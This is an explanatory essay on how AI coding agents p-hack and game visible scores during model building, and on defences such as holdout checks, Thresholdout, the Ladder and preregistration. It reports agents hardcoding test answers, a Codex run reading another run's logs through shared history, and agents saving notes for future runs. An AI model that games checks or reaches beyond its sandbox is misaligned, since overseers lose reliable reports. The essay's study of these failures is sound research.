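In another comparison, Sol reported the same true effect on 49 simulated datasets. It corrected for 18 tests in 40 runs and for none in the other nine, so the effect's significance depended partly on whether Sol happened to make a correction. The effect stayed significant in 30 runs under Sol's own rules and in 39 under a correction based on how often Sol selected that analysis.

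### When agents hold back

The same agents show restraint in other settings. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reported significant results on 74 percent of the trials with no effect, but on the minimum-wage data its selection ratio was almost exactly 1. There it declined to lead with the most significant result because it had looked at about 30. It mentioned Card and Krueger's study in 18.7 percent of its logs, so the published analysis in its training data might have influenced its choice, but disguising the data raised the ratio only to 1.01.

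In *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (February 2026), Asher and colleagues found that the wording of a request can affect whether AI agents p-hack, which means trying different analyses until one gives a low enough p-value. According to the summary in Balani and Panda's *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026), two coding agents analysed four published political science datasets with little or no effect. The agents refused direct requests for significant results as scientific misconduct. When the prompt presented the same search as a way of reporting uncertainty, they searched systematically, and the results became more inflated where the research design left more choices open.

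The simulated trials may have had high rates partly because they asked for a compelling finding without mentioning significance, which gave the agent less reason to refuse, and partly because they left the choice of outcome open.

A prompt can also change the conclusion while barely changing the estimates. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each on the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policy. With a neutral prompt, Claude Code concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in 10 percent of runs. When the prompt told it to select supportive results, that share rose to 90 percent, although the distribution of its estimates barely changed. The agent had left out the rule for turning estimates into a verdict. Replay wouldn't catch this because it corrects a p-value, and every reported estimate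 could be accurate.

Claude Code also ran 2.6 times as many models as its own research plan implied, even with the neutral prompt. Its runs averaged 53 models each, so when a prompt asked for supportive results, Claude Code had many models to choose from.

Giving the agents an anti-immigration point of view changed their methods but not their overall estimates or verdicts. Gunsilius and colleagues tested similar prompts on several generations of language models. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 agents with an anti-immigration persona found significant negative effects, and 9 of 19 with a pro-immigration persona found significant positive ones. With Sonnet 5.5 and Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its persona. Yet Luna behaved worst in the simulated trials, so a model that resists one kind of pressure may not resist another.

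Greater ability doesn't reliably help either. Allen and Peterson gave fourteen language models synthetic data on hospital mergers and hinted at the desired conclusion. The models that were most accurate without the hint were often the most easily swayed by it.

Pressure doesn't always produce false positives. Balani and Panda gave a language model fixed summaries of results and asked it to interpret them. When urged to look for significance in a study too small to settle the question, the model overstated the evidence in all 30 responses, but mostly by declaring too confidently that there was no effect. When told to criticize a real effect brutally, it wrongly cast doubt on the effect in 29 of 30 responses. Another language model scored the responses, so the exact counts are less certain than the pattern.

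### Fixing the analysis in advance

In *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026), Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues describe an agent at Meta that helps staff interpret product experiments. Ordinary code computes every number the agent reports, so it can't make up a result. But in "a number of sessions" it recommended p-hacking, for example by removing readings from unfavourable days. Some users asked it for any seven-day period with a significant result. Meta now audits completed sessions for such searches. Daley and colleagues allow free exploration to track down faults, but want launch decisions to be based on metrics, success criteria and a duration set before the experiment.

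In preregistration, researchers publish their hypothesis and planned analysis before collecting data. If an agent must follow a complete plan of this kind, its p-value needs no correction for selection, but the agent can no longer use what it learns from the data to choose a better analysis.

Preregistration works less well when a language model does the measuring, for example by labelling texts, because researchers can try several prompts on an available model and then register the one whose results they like. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) therefore proposes registering the prompts, the settings, the analysis and a list of eligible model families, then running the study on the first eligible model released afterwards. Researchers can't tune their prompts to that model because it doesn't exist yet when they register them.

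Thomas and colleagues tested this with 20 language models and 11 configurations of prompts and settings. One task was to detect AI-written text among peer reviews from 2020, where the true share should be zero. The other was to judge which of two days in someone's food diary had fewer calories, where each day should come out lower half the time. When a configuration produced a false effect on one model, the effect disappeared on the next model in 73.9 percent of cases for the reviews and 72.7 percent for the diaries. They also preregistered their own experiment. Of seven configurations that had produced a false effect on the previous model, six did not produce one on the first eligible model released afterwards.

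The diary result is weak evidence about whether prompts transfer between models. An effect counted as false if the second day won at least 53 of the 100 comparisons. If each comparison were a coin flip, the second day would reach 53 wins about 31 percent of the time, so an effect would fail to repeat about 69 percent of the time, which is close to the observed rate. The protocol is still useful if it screens out effects produced by chance, but more than a quarter of the false effects passed it.

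When an automated model builder adapts to a fixed dataset, confirming its result requires new data. Waiting for the next language model would do little, because the same Stan program would get the same lucky score on the same data.

### Could replay correct a predictive check or a held-out score?

Gunsilius and colleagues apply replay only to significance tests, so its use in model checking is untested. The formula requires uniform p-values, so a builder would first have to recalibrate posterior predictive p-values, which bunch around 0.5.

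The builder also has the opposite incentive, which is to avoid a low p-value. Suppose a model has a recalibrated p-value of 0.08, and the builder picks that model in 1 percent of replays where the p-value is 0.08 or less but in 10 percent of the others. The selection ratio is then about 0.11, and the corrected p-value is about 0.009. The model that barely passed now clearly fails, because a correct model that the builder kept would rarely have such a low p-value. But the correction would change a p-value near 0.5 very little. The negative binomial model that ignored two groups of patients passed its visible checks comfortably, so replaying the builder wouldn't expose the problem.

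Held-out scores look more promising. The null hypothesis could be that a revised model predicts no better than the original, and the p-value could be based on the difference in log density between the two models at each test point. Replay would then estimate how much more often the builder accepts that revision when it happens to score well. Replay suits a chain of revisions better than a formula that treats the candidates as separate draws.

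Small datasets would make this difficult. AutoStan's large grouped dataset had 800 training cases and 200 test cases in 20 groups. A tenth of it would leave four training cases and one test case per group, and a sensible builder would choose simpler models for so little data. The exact final model might also never appear again after many revisions. Replaying a single revision from the same starting program would make matches more likely, but it would correct only for that step. Replaying also takes a lot of computation, since 240 replays of a builder that may try 20 models could require 4,800 fits.

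## How much do withheld data and withheld checks help?

A check run on withheld data has a dependable error rate and exposes models that mainly fit noise. Withheld checks can also expose faults that no amount of similar data would reveal. Both become less useful once the builder learns the results and revises the model. A small dataset may also have too few observations to hold any back.

A user can withhold three things from the builder: the observations used for the check, the test statistic, which determines what feature of the data the check compares, and the details of a failure, such as the size of the discrepancy or the correct answer. Withholding one doesn't mean the others are withheld. AutoStan's agent, for example, couldn't read the test data, but it knew the metric and saw the exact score after every attempt.

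### Predictive checks on held-out data

Posterior predictive p-values bunch around 0.5 because the same data set the parameters and test the result. Moran and colleagues avoid this with a holdout predictive check:

1. Split the data at random into y_obs and y_new.
2. Fit the model to y_obs alone.
3. Simulate many datasets of the same size as y_new from the fitted model.
4. Count how often the test statistic T is at least as large in the simulated data as in y_new.

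p = Pr(T(y_rep) ≥ T(y_new) | y_obs, y_new)

Take the normal model with known standard deviation σ and a flat prior for the mean, where the posterior predictive p-value for the sample mean is always 0.5. With n observations in each half, the holdout version is

p = 1 − Φ((ȳ_new − ȳ_obs) / √(2σ²/n))

If the model is correct, the denominator is exactly the standard deviation of the difference between the two means, so p is uniform. If the data come from a Cauchy distribution, averaging more of them doesn't make their mean less variable, so the gap between the two means doesn't shrink as the model predicts. With enough data, the check still uses the mean as its statistic but rejects the normal model almost every time, which the recalibrated p-values couldn't do.

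The holdout check also detected the overfitted regression with 100 predictors and 50 observations. Moran and colleagues prove that the check's p-values are uniform for a correct model in large samples, provided the statistic is roughly normal. In their simulations, the check also worked well for some statistics that were not roughly normal.

Li and Huggins (2022), in *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks*, arrived at the same check independently and worked out how often it misses a wrong model. If the model can't reproduce the average value of the statistic, the check will find the fault given enough data. If the model gets the average right but the spread wrong, more data may not help. For a Poisson model checked on its mean at the 5 percent level, the rejection rate approaches

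2 · Φ(−1.96 / ρ), where ρ² = true variance / variance in the model

The table applies this formula to the variance ratios that Li and Huggins simulated, plus the correct model.

| True variance / model's variance | Rejection rate in large samples |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6% |
| 0.9 | 3.9% |
| 1 (correct model) | 5% |
| 5 | 38% |
| 21 | 67% |
| 201 | 89% |

A model that predicts too much variation is less likely to fail a check than a correct model. In Li and Huggins's simulations, the rejection rate for the check on withheld data stayed near 90 percent as the sample grew, even when the true variance was 201 times the model's. An ordinary posterior predictive check on the mean never rejected any of these models. When Li and Huggins used the average of the squared counts instead, both checks detected the extreme case nearly every time in large samples, so choosing a better statistic helped more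 than withholding data.

They also propose a divided check without this ceiling. It splits the data into k parts, runs a separate holdout check on each, and tests whether the k p-values look uniform. With many p-values, this test can detect a fault that makes them only slightly too extreme or too central. In the simulations, the divided check eventually found every fault except the ratio of 0.9.

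### What splitting costs

Holding out half the data weakens the check. Suppose a fault shifts a statistic by three standard errors when it is computed on all the data, and the statistic is independent of the parameter estimates. An ordinary test at the 5 percent level would find the fault 85 percent of the time. On half the data, the same shift is 2.1 standard errors, and the rate falls to 56 percent. Moran and colleagues acknowledge this loss. They note that a posterior predictive check would avoid it if the statistic is independent of the estimates, but that analysts often can't tell whether it is.

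The divided check needs far more data. Li and Huggins suggest setting k, the number of parts, to about the square root of the sample size. With 5,000 observations, that makes about 65 parts of 77 observations, and each part has to supply data for both fitting and checking. With the 200 test cases in AutoStan's larger runs, it would make 13 parts of 15 cases, too few to fit most models worth checking.

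The p-value also depends on how the data happen to be split in half. A builder that could redraw the split would have another way to search for a passing result, so the user should fix the split in advance.

How the user splits structured data determines which faults the check can find. In a hierarchical model, holding out some observations from every group tests how well the model describes variation within groups, while holding out whole groups tests how well it predicts new groups. In a time series, the user can hold out scattered years or the final years, but only the final years would test whether a curve such as the quartic fitted to the peregrine falcon counts can be extended to later years. The split can also rule out some statistics, because the check can only use those that make sense on part of the data.

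### Why a holdout wears out

A held-out result is trustworthy because the model doesn't depend on the held-out data. If the builder revises the model because it failed the check, the model begins to depend on that data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* illustrates the danger with a simulation by the statistician David Freedman. He picked the predictors that had significant t-statistics, ran a regression on them with the same data, and found apparently significant relationships where none existed.

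A held-out check usually becomes unreliable more slowly than a posterior predictive check as the builder revises against it, because the builder still estimates any new parameter from the training half. If the builder can't read the held-out data directly, they affect only its choice of structure, but choices that fit those data by chance still add up over many revisions.

### The reusable holdout

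The same work proposes an algorithm, Thresholdout, that reveals as little about the holdout as possible. The analyst can use the training data freely but can access the holdout only through Thresholdout.

1. The analyst submits a function with values between 0 and 1, such as whether a model misclassifies a case.
2. The software averages the function over the training data and over the holdout.
3. If the two averages are close, it confirms this and reveals nothing else.
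4. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout average with random noise added.

(The paper's introduction gives the training average in the last step, but the analyst could compute that without help.) The noise comes from differential privacy, a set of methods for publishing statistics that barely depend on any one record. If no single case can noticeably affect the answers, the analyst can't tailor a model to the quirks of individual cases.

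The number of questions that Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the holdout size, n, as long as the analyst overfits no more than about n² times. This limit is generous in theory, but its exact value depends on constants that matter when n is small. Some limit is unavoidable because, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can accurately answer many more than n² such questions from an adversary who knows the true distribution.

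Thresholdout works poorly on small datasets. With 200 held-out cases and a 20 percent error rate, chance moves the holdout average by about 3 percentage points. Avoiding constant false alarms would require a threshold of about 6 points, so a model whose true error rate was 4 points worse than its training error would pass. With 5,000 cases, a threshold of about 1 point would be enough. A single case can also move an average over 200 cases by 0.5 points, and the noise Thresholdout adds has to be large compared with that.

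A second algorithm, SparseValidate, answers only yes-or-no questions about the holdout, such as whether the NLPD is below some value. It protects the holdout by limiting how many different sequences of answers are possible. If a builder asks 20 questions and the software stops after the second failure, there are at most 211 possible sequences, compared with about a million for 20 unrestricted answers. By the earlier formula for feedback, this reduces the margin of error for 1,000 test cases from 0.094 to 0.067. For 200 cases, it is still 0.15. SparseValidate doesn't require a score with a fixed range, but the user needs some other way to know how often a fixed model would pass by luck.

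*The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes a holdout that also returns only pass or fail. A scientist would explore one part of the data freely and use the holdout only to confirm hypotheses before publication. Automated builders could work the same way, seeing scores on one part of the data and only rare pass-or-fail results on the other.

### The Ladder

Competition organisers need to publish scores, so a bare yes or no isn't enough for them. As *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* notes, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed a method for this case in 2015. Their algorithm, the Ladder, works as follows:

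1. The organiser scores each new submission on the hidden data.
2. If it beats the best published score by more than a fixed step, the organiser publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of the step.
3. Otherwise the organiser repeats the old best score, and the competitor doesn't learn how close the submission came.

With a step of 0.01 and an error rate that starts at 0.5, the published score can improve at most 50 times, however many models people submit. Blum and Hardt use this to limit the number of possible feedback sequences and prove that the published best stays close to the true performance of the best model submitted so far. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the gap is about n^(−1/3) for n hidden cases, which is 0.03 for 50,000 cases and 0.17 for 200. Like the other guarantees, this describes the worst case.

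In a more practical version, the step is the standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best, computed case by case. AutoStan could adopt this rule with one extra line of code. The rule would probably have rejected all four doubtful changes on AutoStan's large grouped dataset, and it would easily have accepted the big early improvements on the other datasets.

### Two coding agents and a visible score

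All these guarantees treat the builder as a possible adversary. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) instead tested what agents actually do with a visible score, using a production task from an app that helps people memorise the Quran. Given an error-prone speech transcript, the app has to work out which verses someone recited, divide the transcript by verse, and reject recordings that aren't recitation.

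The researchers had 258 labelled recordings. The score was the sum of the error rates for detecting verses, splitting the transcript and rejecting other speech, so lower was better. A program that did nothing scored 2.0. The researchers gave the task to Claude Code (with Claude Opus 4.8) and OpenAI's Codex (with GPT-5.5), running each three times for at most 30 experiments or one hour per run. The agents could edit their own program but not the scoring code, and they kept a change only if it lowered the score.

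In the first study, the agents worked on the same recordings used to score them. When a program got a recording wrong, the failure report printed the correct verse numbers.

All six runs arrived at much the same algorithm, which standardises the spelling, uses short word sequences to find the right chapter, and aligns the transcript with the text. After 13 experiments, Codex scored between 0.026 and 0.044 and Claude Code between 0.062 and 0.088. Claude Code stopped around then, describing the remaining failures as unwinnable and refusing to write special cases for individual recordings. Codex continued, mostly by writing such special cases. For example, one of its programs contained a garbled transcript and the matching verse.

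The researchers counted the distinct verse numbers written into each final program. Codex's three programs had 39, 19 and 41, and Claude Code's had none. The count could include a few legitimate constants, but too few to explain the difference. Two of Codex's programs scored slightly better than the answer key, which got 0.008 because two of its labels were inconsistent. The instructions did not forbid hardcoding, so both agents had followed them.

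### After the researchers changed the harness

For a second, preregistered study, Askarbekuly and colleagues made four changes to the harness, the software and rules around the agent:

- They held out 107 of the recordings and let the agents optimise on the other 151.
- The failure report no longer printed the correct verse numbers.
- They told both agents about the held-out set and warned that memorised answers wouldn't transfer.
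- Each run started in a fresh copy of the project, with no access to other runs.

Codex's new programs contained no hardcoded verse numbers. The table gives the average over three runs.

| Score (lower is better) | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| First study, visible recordings | 0.078 | 0.007 |
| Second study, training recordings | 0.069 | 0.020 |
| Second study, held-out recordings | 0.121 | 0.251 |
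| The same, without the part for rejecting other speech | 0.121 | 0.085 |

Codex did worse than Claude Code on the full held-out score because of a single recording. Only two of the held-out recordings weren't recitation, and one Codex program failed to reject one of them, which added 0.5 to that run's score. On the other two parts of the score, Codex's code transferred better than Claude Code's and varied less between runs, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. They had also predicted that Codex would show a much larger gap between training and held-out scores. It did, at 0.231 against 0.052 for Claude Code, but without that one recording Codex's gap would have been about 0.064. With three runs per agent, the ranking could easily change in a repeat.

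The study can't show which of the four changes stopped the memorisation. A held-out set that the agent doesn't know about can reveal hardcoding but can't prevent it. Hardcoding a training answer would still have improved the training score, which determined whether the agent kept a revision. The most likely causes are therefore the warning and the missing verse numbers, perhaps together. The paper's conclusion credits "one paragraph of disclosure", but its discussion attributes the result to all four changes together and suggests an experiment that varies only the disclosure.

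The fourth change turned out to be necessary to withhold anything. While preparing the second study, the researchers found that in one run Codex had used the shared version history to read old logs and an unfinished solution from a Claude Code run. Claude Code twice saved notes for "future runs" in its own long-term memory. The researchers discarded the contaminated attempts and started again.

The best program now runs in the app. It scored 0.079 on the held-out recordings, against 0.760 for the hand-built program it replaced, which wasn't designed for this metric. The researchers chose the new program by its held-out score, so 0.079 is probably slightly optimistic, but the old program's score is so much worse that this hardly affects the decision to replace it.

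### More cases of the same kind, or a different kind of test

Two benchmarks for coding agents show how much the choice of withheld material matters. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents 154 programming problems in a folder where they could read and edit the test files, and withheld a random sample of up to ten of the original tests per problem. With models from 2025, Codex hardcoded answers in 0.7 percent of cases and Claude Code in 2.1 percent on the 145 problems with sound tests. On the other nine problems, where the tests rejected some valid answers, the rates were 44 and 33 percent.

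The withheld tests caught hardcoding reasonably well, but three of Claude Code's programs passed every test, visible and withheld, with shortcuts that didn't solve the general problem. The withheld tests were a random sample of the original tests, which didn't cover the cases where the shortcuts failed. A few legitimate programs also failed one withheld test because they missed an edge case or ran too slowly. A language model that read the code made fewer mistakes, but people checked mainly the programs that some method had flagged, so they may have missed other mistakes.

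In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) withheld a different kind of test. Their visible tests checked each feature of a program separately, while the withheld ones combined features as a real user would. On 30 tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system, nearly all agents did very well on the visible tests, but their results on the withheld tests varied widely. One database program passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the withheld ones, because its parts didn't share the information needed to work together.

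In the most extreme case, Codex was supposed to write a compiler but instead stored the expected outputs for the visible tests in a 2,900-line table. The table passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the withheld ones. Earlier in the same search, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the withheld ones. The search procedure chose the table because it used only the visible score.

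Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two pass rates the reward hacking gap, but it also includes honest failures, because combining features is harder than building them separately. They acknowledge that the database program wasn't a deliberate exploit. They also caution that a small gap doesn't prove a program correct, because the withheld tests are finite too.

The same distinction applies to statistical models. A holdout check on the pooled mean or variance wouldn't expose the negative binomial model that ignores the difference between two groups of patients, no matter how many new patients from the same clinics it used. Someone would have to think of a different statistic that does.

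### Taking the accept decision away from the agent

A withheld check has no effect if the agent can accept its own model without it. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (Srinivasan and Paragiri, 2026), a separate program decides whether to accept the agent's choice. After the agent finishes an evaluation, the program passes a summary of the evidence to a language-model judge, and can then demote the agent's choice or reopen a search that the agent had ended.

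The researchers tested this on a model of how much land burns in wildfires around the world. The agent searched for a better formula and could see a global score, but not the grouping of regions used in their analysis. In one run, it produced two versions of the same idea.

| Candidate | Global score (higher is better) | Change in the boreal forest score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger correction | 0.6774 | −0.086 | Rejected |
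| Gentler correction | 0.6767 | −0.004 | Accepted |

The global scores are too close to distinguish. The stronger correction reduced predicted burning where the model had overestimated it, but also in northern forests that do burn. The judge was GPT-5.5, the same language model as the agent, so it had no advantage in ability, but it had the regional results and hadn't produced the candidates.

Srinivasan and Paragiri point out that this is a single run, and they leave open how often the outside decision would change a result. But it does suggest that when the visible score can't separate several models, a withheld check can choose between them with almost no loss in that score. AutoStan's late revisions, whose scores differed by a few thousandths, would be good candidates for such a check.

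Moving the decision to an outside program protects the evidence only temporarily. When the program reopens a search and tells the agent why, the agent learns about the regional results and can start to optimise them. AIRA2 avoided this by applying its last withheld score only after the search had ended.

### Explain the failure or end the run?

When a model fails a withheld check, the user can explain the failure to help the builder repair the model, but doing so reveals the check. A later pass is then weaker evidence that the model is good. Withholding the explanation preserves the check's value, but the builder learns only that the model is bad.

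In *SoL-Pi*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) had agents search for ways to make the software around a coding agent use fewer tokens. The researchers fixed the metrics and tolerances beforehand and froze each candidate before the withheld evaluation. If a candidate failed, they rejected it without sending the results back to the search. They wanted to stop the agents from patching each failure with a fix for that particular task.

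Even so, Liu and colleagues did some selection on the withheld tasks when reporting their results. Besides the complete system, they report a "Performance" version, the one of four mechanisms that scored best on the final benchmark. For one language model, this version averaged 47.2, compared with 44.8 for the original software. A different mechanism scored best for the other language model. Because they picked each mechanism by its final score, some of that 5 percent gain may be luck.

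Ending the run after a failed check also does not protect the check if the user starts another run. Suppose each run ends with a different wrong model, and each wrong model has a 20 percent chance of passing. If the user restarts after every failure, the chance of a false pass within five runs is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. The final run's log would show a model that passed its withheld check on the first attempt.

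Explaining failures can do more good than harm. When Zhao and colleagues let agents see tests that combined features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 to 9 percentage points, with the withheld tests unchanged. The agent had been capable of writing the better program but had lacked the information it needed. On the compiler task, however, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed.

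A partial explanation is a reasonable compromise. Askarbekuly and colleagues recommend that failure reports include the input and the program's answer but never the correct answer. For a statistical model, the user could report that the residuals depend on a variable the model ignores, without saying how large the discrepancy is. The builder would then have to find the structure in the training data, and could estimate it from the same data.

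With enough data, the user can also split the withheld observations into batches, explain each failure fully, and test the next attempt on a new batch. But splitting 200 observations into five batches would leave only 40 in each, and scores on a batch would be 2.2 times as noisy as scores on all 200.

### Scoring the model on new observations

The choice is much easier when the builder can collect more data. *Model Discovery Agent* describes a system that designs its own experiments, for example by choosing the concentrations, temperature and acidity for a chemical reaction. It keeps a weighted collection of candidate models and picks the experiment for which their predictions differ most. It can compare the best model's prediction with the new result before adding that result to the data. If the error is too large, a language model proposes new candidates.

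Each observation serves as withheld data once and as training data afterwards. The builder can see every detail of a failure without compromising the next test, because that test will use an observation that doesn't exist yet. This works only if the system scores each prediction before refitting the model. The system may also, or instead, check how well the model fits all the data collected so far, which is an ordinary visible check.

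One new observation is a weak test, and experiments are expensive. The system ran 22 in its chemistry tasks and only four in its glucose tasks, beyond the few it started with. A moderately wrong model could predict several new results acceptably by luck.

New experiments have an advantage over a random holdout because they can test the model under conditions the earlier data didn't cover. Accurate predictions under those conditions are better evidence for a model, but they don't prove that its structure is right. In one chemistry example, the system found the true formula multiplied by three factors that don't belong in it. This model passed because its error of 0.033 was below the benchmark's pass mark of 0.05.

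Choosing experiments by disagreement also makes the system less likely to test for faults that all its candidates share. If every candidate ignores acidity, changing the acidity won't make their predictions disagree, so the system has no reason to vary it.

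## What does a record of passed checks tell someone who must rely on the model?

A passed check is evidence for a model only if a bad model would probably have failed it. Repeated attempts give a bad model more chances to pass, so a pass can be fairly strong evidence or almost none, depending on how many attempts came before it. This matters especially when someone uses the model to prove that another system is safe, because a fault in the model can make the proof worthless.

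### How much a pass is worth

Suppose a good model passes a check with probability 0.95 and a bad one with probability 0.20. By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds that the model is good by 0.95 / 0.20, or 4.75. A reader who started at even odds would now be 83 percent sure that the model is good.

Suppose the builder may try n times and reports only that it got a pass. A bad model passes at least once with probability 1 − 0.8ⁿ, and a good model with probability 1 − 0.05ⁿ.

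| Attempts allowed | Bad model gets through | Odds multiplied by | Confidence, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.75 | 83% |
| 2 | 36% | 2.8 | 73% |
| 5 | 67% | 1.5 | 60% |
| 10 | 89% | 1.1 | 53% |

The table assumes that attempts are independent, but a builder usually repeats a check on the same data with a similar model, so the results tend to agree. As a simple example, suppose that a single result decides all ten attempts with probability c, and that the attempts are otherwise independent. Any two attempts then have correlation c. At a correlation of 0.5, a bad model passes at least one attempt 55 percent of the time, and a pass multiplies the odds by 1.8. At 0.9, the figures are 27 percent and 3.5. If all ten results are always the same, retrying doesn't help a bad model, and a pass multiplies the odds by the full 4.75.

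A builder that learns from its failures can get a bad model to pass in fewer attempts than one that retries independently. If a bad model's chance of passing rises from 0.2 to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 over four attempts, it has an 83 percent chance of passing at least once. With independent retries at 0.2 each, it would take eight attempts to reach that figure.

The table also assumes that the builder's models are either all good or all bad, as when the builder misses the same variable every time. If each attempt instead has its own chance of being good, a pass still multiplies the odds that the model is good by 4.75, however many earlier models failed. The starting odds are those of a typical attempt, so if one attempt in ten is good, a model that passes has only a 35 percent chance of being good.

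### What the report has to contain

Suppose a report lists two failures followed by a pass. If the builder only changed the random seed or redrew the data split, all three results come from testing the same model. A bad model produces this sequence with probability 0.8 · 0.8 · 0.2 = 0.128 and a good one with probability 0.05 · 0.05 · 0.95 = 0.0024, so the record favours a bad model by 54 to 1. If the builder added a missing predictor after the second failure, the failures came from testing a different model, and the pass could favour the revised model being good by up to 4.75 to 1.

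To judge the evidence, a reader therefore needs to know:

- How many attempts the builder made, including reruns and any runs that the user abandoned.
- Which checks were visible. The 0.20 applies to a particular fault, and the negative binomial model that ignored two groups of patients would pass checks on the pooled mean and variance about as often as a correct model. Five passes multiply the odds by about 2,400 if each check gives independent evidence, but by only 4.75 if all five always agree.
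- What the user withheld, and how often the user applied it. After ten visible attempts, one pass on a withheld check with the same error rates can be worth more than everything before it.
- What the builder changed after each failure, and what it knew about the failure at the time.

The log should also record which code computed the score, since a program capable of likelihood hacking can pass whatever it predicts.

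Even a complete log doesn't contain the 0.95 and 0.20, but a user could estimate them by running the whole builder on simulated datasets, some with a known trap, and counting how often it ends with a pass. This would evaluate the whole procedure, as the replay correction for p-values does, instead of only the final model.

### A record with almost no information

In a recent experiment, nearly every generated model passed its checks. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to turn written descriptions into world models, which are formal lists of the players, the possible states and actions, and the probability of each outcome. For nine simple games, the researchers had written reference world models to compare with the results.

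A mechanical audit of 135 models checked, for example, that the probabilities summed to 1 and that states were reachable. All 28 models that matched the reference exactly passed, but so did 106 of the other 107. A pass therefore multiplies the odds of an exact match by only 1.01. All 135 models passed an automated checklist of required content, so passing it provided no evidence of an exact match.

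Some of the other models may be reasonable alternatives, because the comparison penalises a different level of detail. Others were plainly wrong. In one bidding game, Claude Opus 5 invented bid levels that the description explicitly excluded, producing a model with 101 states. Djaffal and colleagues point out that such changes would alter any safety measure computed from the model, such as whether an action can be reversed, though they didn't measure this effect.

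The paper also reports the number of attempts. Of the 135 models, 124 were valid at first, and making the rest valid took 30 repair calls. In one of the three runs, five faulty models needed 23 of those calls. The audit's 134 passes seem to include repaired models, although the paper describes its results as first attempts.

### When a guarantee depends on the model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes safety guarantees with three parts. A world model describes how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. If a self-driving car's world model leaves out pedestrians who step from behind a bus, the verifier can correctly prove that the car never hits a pedestrian in the model, even though the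 real car could hit one who steps out this way.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they could offer. Level 0 has no explicit model, and level 1 uses a trained black-box simulator. At level 2, a machine-learned system generates causal models, and developers test whether it gives enough credence to specific human-made models, such as those in the scientific literature. At level 3, human experts fully audit the models. At level 4, a formal proof shows that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world.

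Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write world models as probabilistic programs, which many automated model builders also produce. Depending on the audit, such programs could reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4. They expect predictive accuracy to be one of the main difficulties. A good score on past data would help, but repeated revision weakens this kind of evidence. An expert audit can find a missing variable that no visible check would reveal, if the expert knows it should be there.

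They also show how a guarantee could allow for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001, the formula gives 90 percent for 100 steps but 37 percent for 1,000. These figures are only as reliable as the value of ε, which someone has to justify with evidence from outside the proof.

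### Rare events and new conditions

A clean test record is weak evidence about rare events. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without needing its test driver. Even a vehicle that averages three failures per million miles would have a 5 percent chance of such a record, so one cannot safely conclude from it that the vehicle fails less than once per million miles. If a developer tested ten equally unsafe versions and reported the best, the chance that the reported record was clean would be about 40 percent.

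Revision can remove rare events from a model. Suppose a disaster has a probability of 0.001 per observation, and the model correctly includes it. A test set of 200 observations has an 82 percent chance of containing no disasters. If it contains none, deleting the disaster from the model improves the NLPD by 0.001 per observation, and AutoStan accepted gains that small.

New conditions can make a long record irrelevant. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people might drive more aggressively around autonomous vehicles once they got used to them. A record of a million earlier miles would then cover traffic conditions that no longer existed.

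A planner that uses the model makes rare errors more dangerous. If the model wrongly predicts a huge benefit from one plan in 1,000, a test on 200 random plans will probably miss the error, but a planner that compares 10,000 plans will almost certainly encounter such a plan and choose it. This is one reason good average accuracy isn't enough. Yu (2026) surveys the field in *Towards Safe World Models* and also concludes that predictive accuracy alone can't establish safety.

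### A predictor without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues call such errors "false treasures" and propose a "Scientist AI" that would answer questions but have no goals of its own. One part would generate theories that explain the data, and another would average the theories' predictions, weighted by each theory's plausibility. Training would use a fixed objective that doesn't depend on what happens after the system gives an answer. They argue that this would remove the incentive to influence events, which could otherwise lead a powerful system to exploit its reward.

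This system is intended as a guardrail that estimates whether another AI's proposed action would cause harm. Suppose a theory with a weight of 0.9 predicts no harm, and another with a weight of 0.1 predicts harm with probability 0.3. A system that used only the theory with the higher weight would estimate no risk. The weighted average is a 3 percent chance of harm, enough to block the action if the limit is 1 percent.

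This protection is weaker for hazards that have never appeared in the data. A theory's weight depends on how well it fits the data and how simple it is, and each extra bit of description halves its prior probability. If two theories fit the past equally well, but one needs ten extra bits to describe an unseen hazard, that theory gets 1/1,024 of the other's weight. Even if it predicts certain harm and the other predicts none, the risk averaged across the two is only about 0.1 percent. Bengio and colleagues use the same arithmetic to argue that theories with hidden agendas would get little weight, but it also applies to theories that describe real hazards.

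*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* also proposes training the system on simulated examples of rare situations. This could improve its answers about hazards that its theories include, but not about those that every theory leaves out. The paper acknowledges that the search for theories could miss good ones, and suggests at least including those that human scientists have already proposed.

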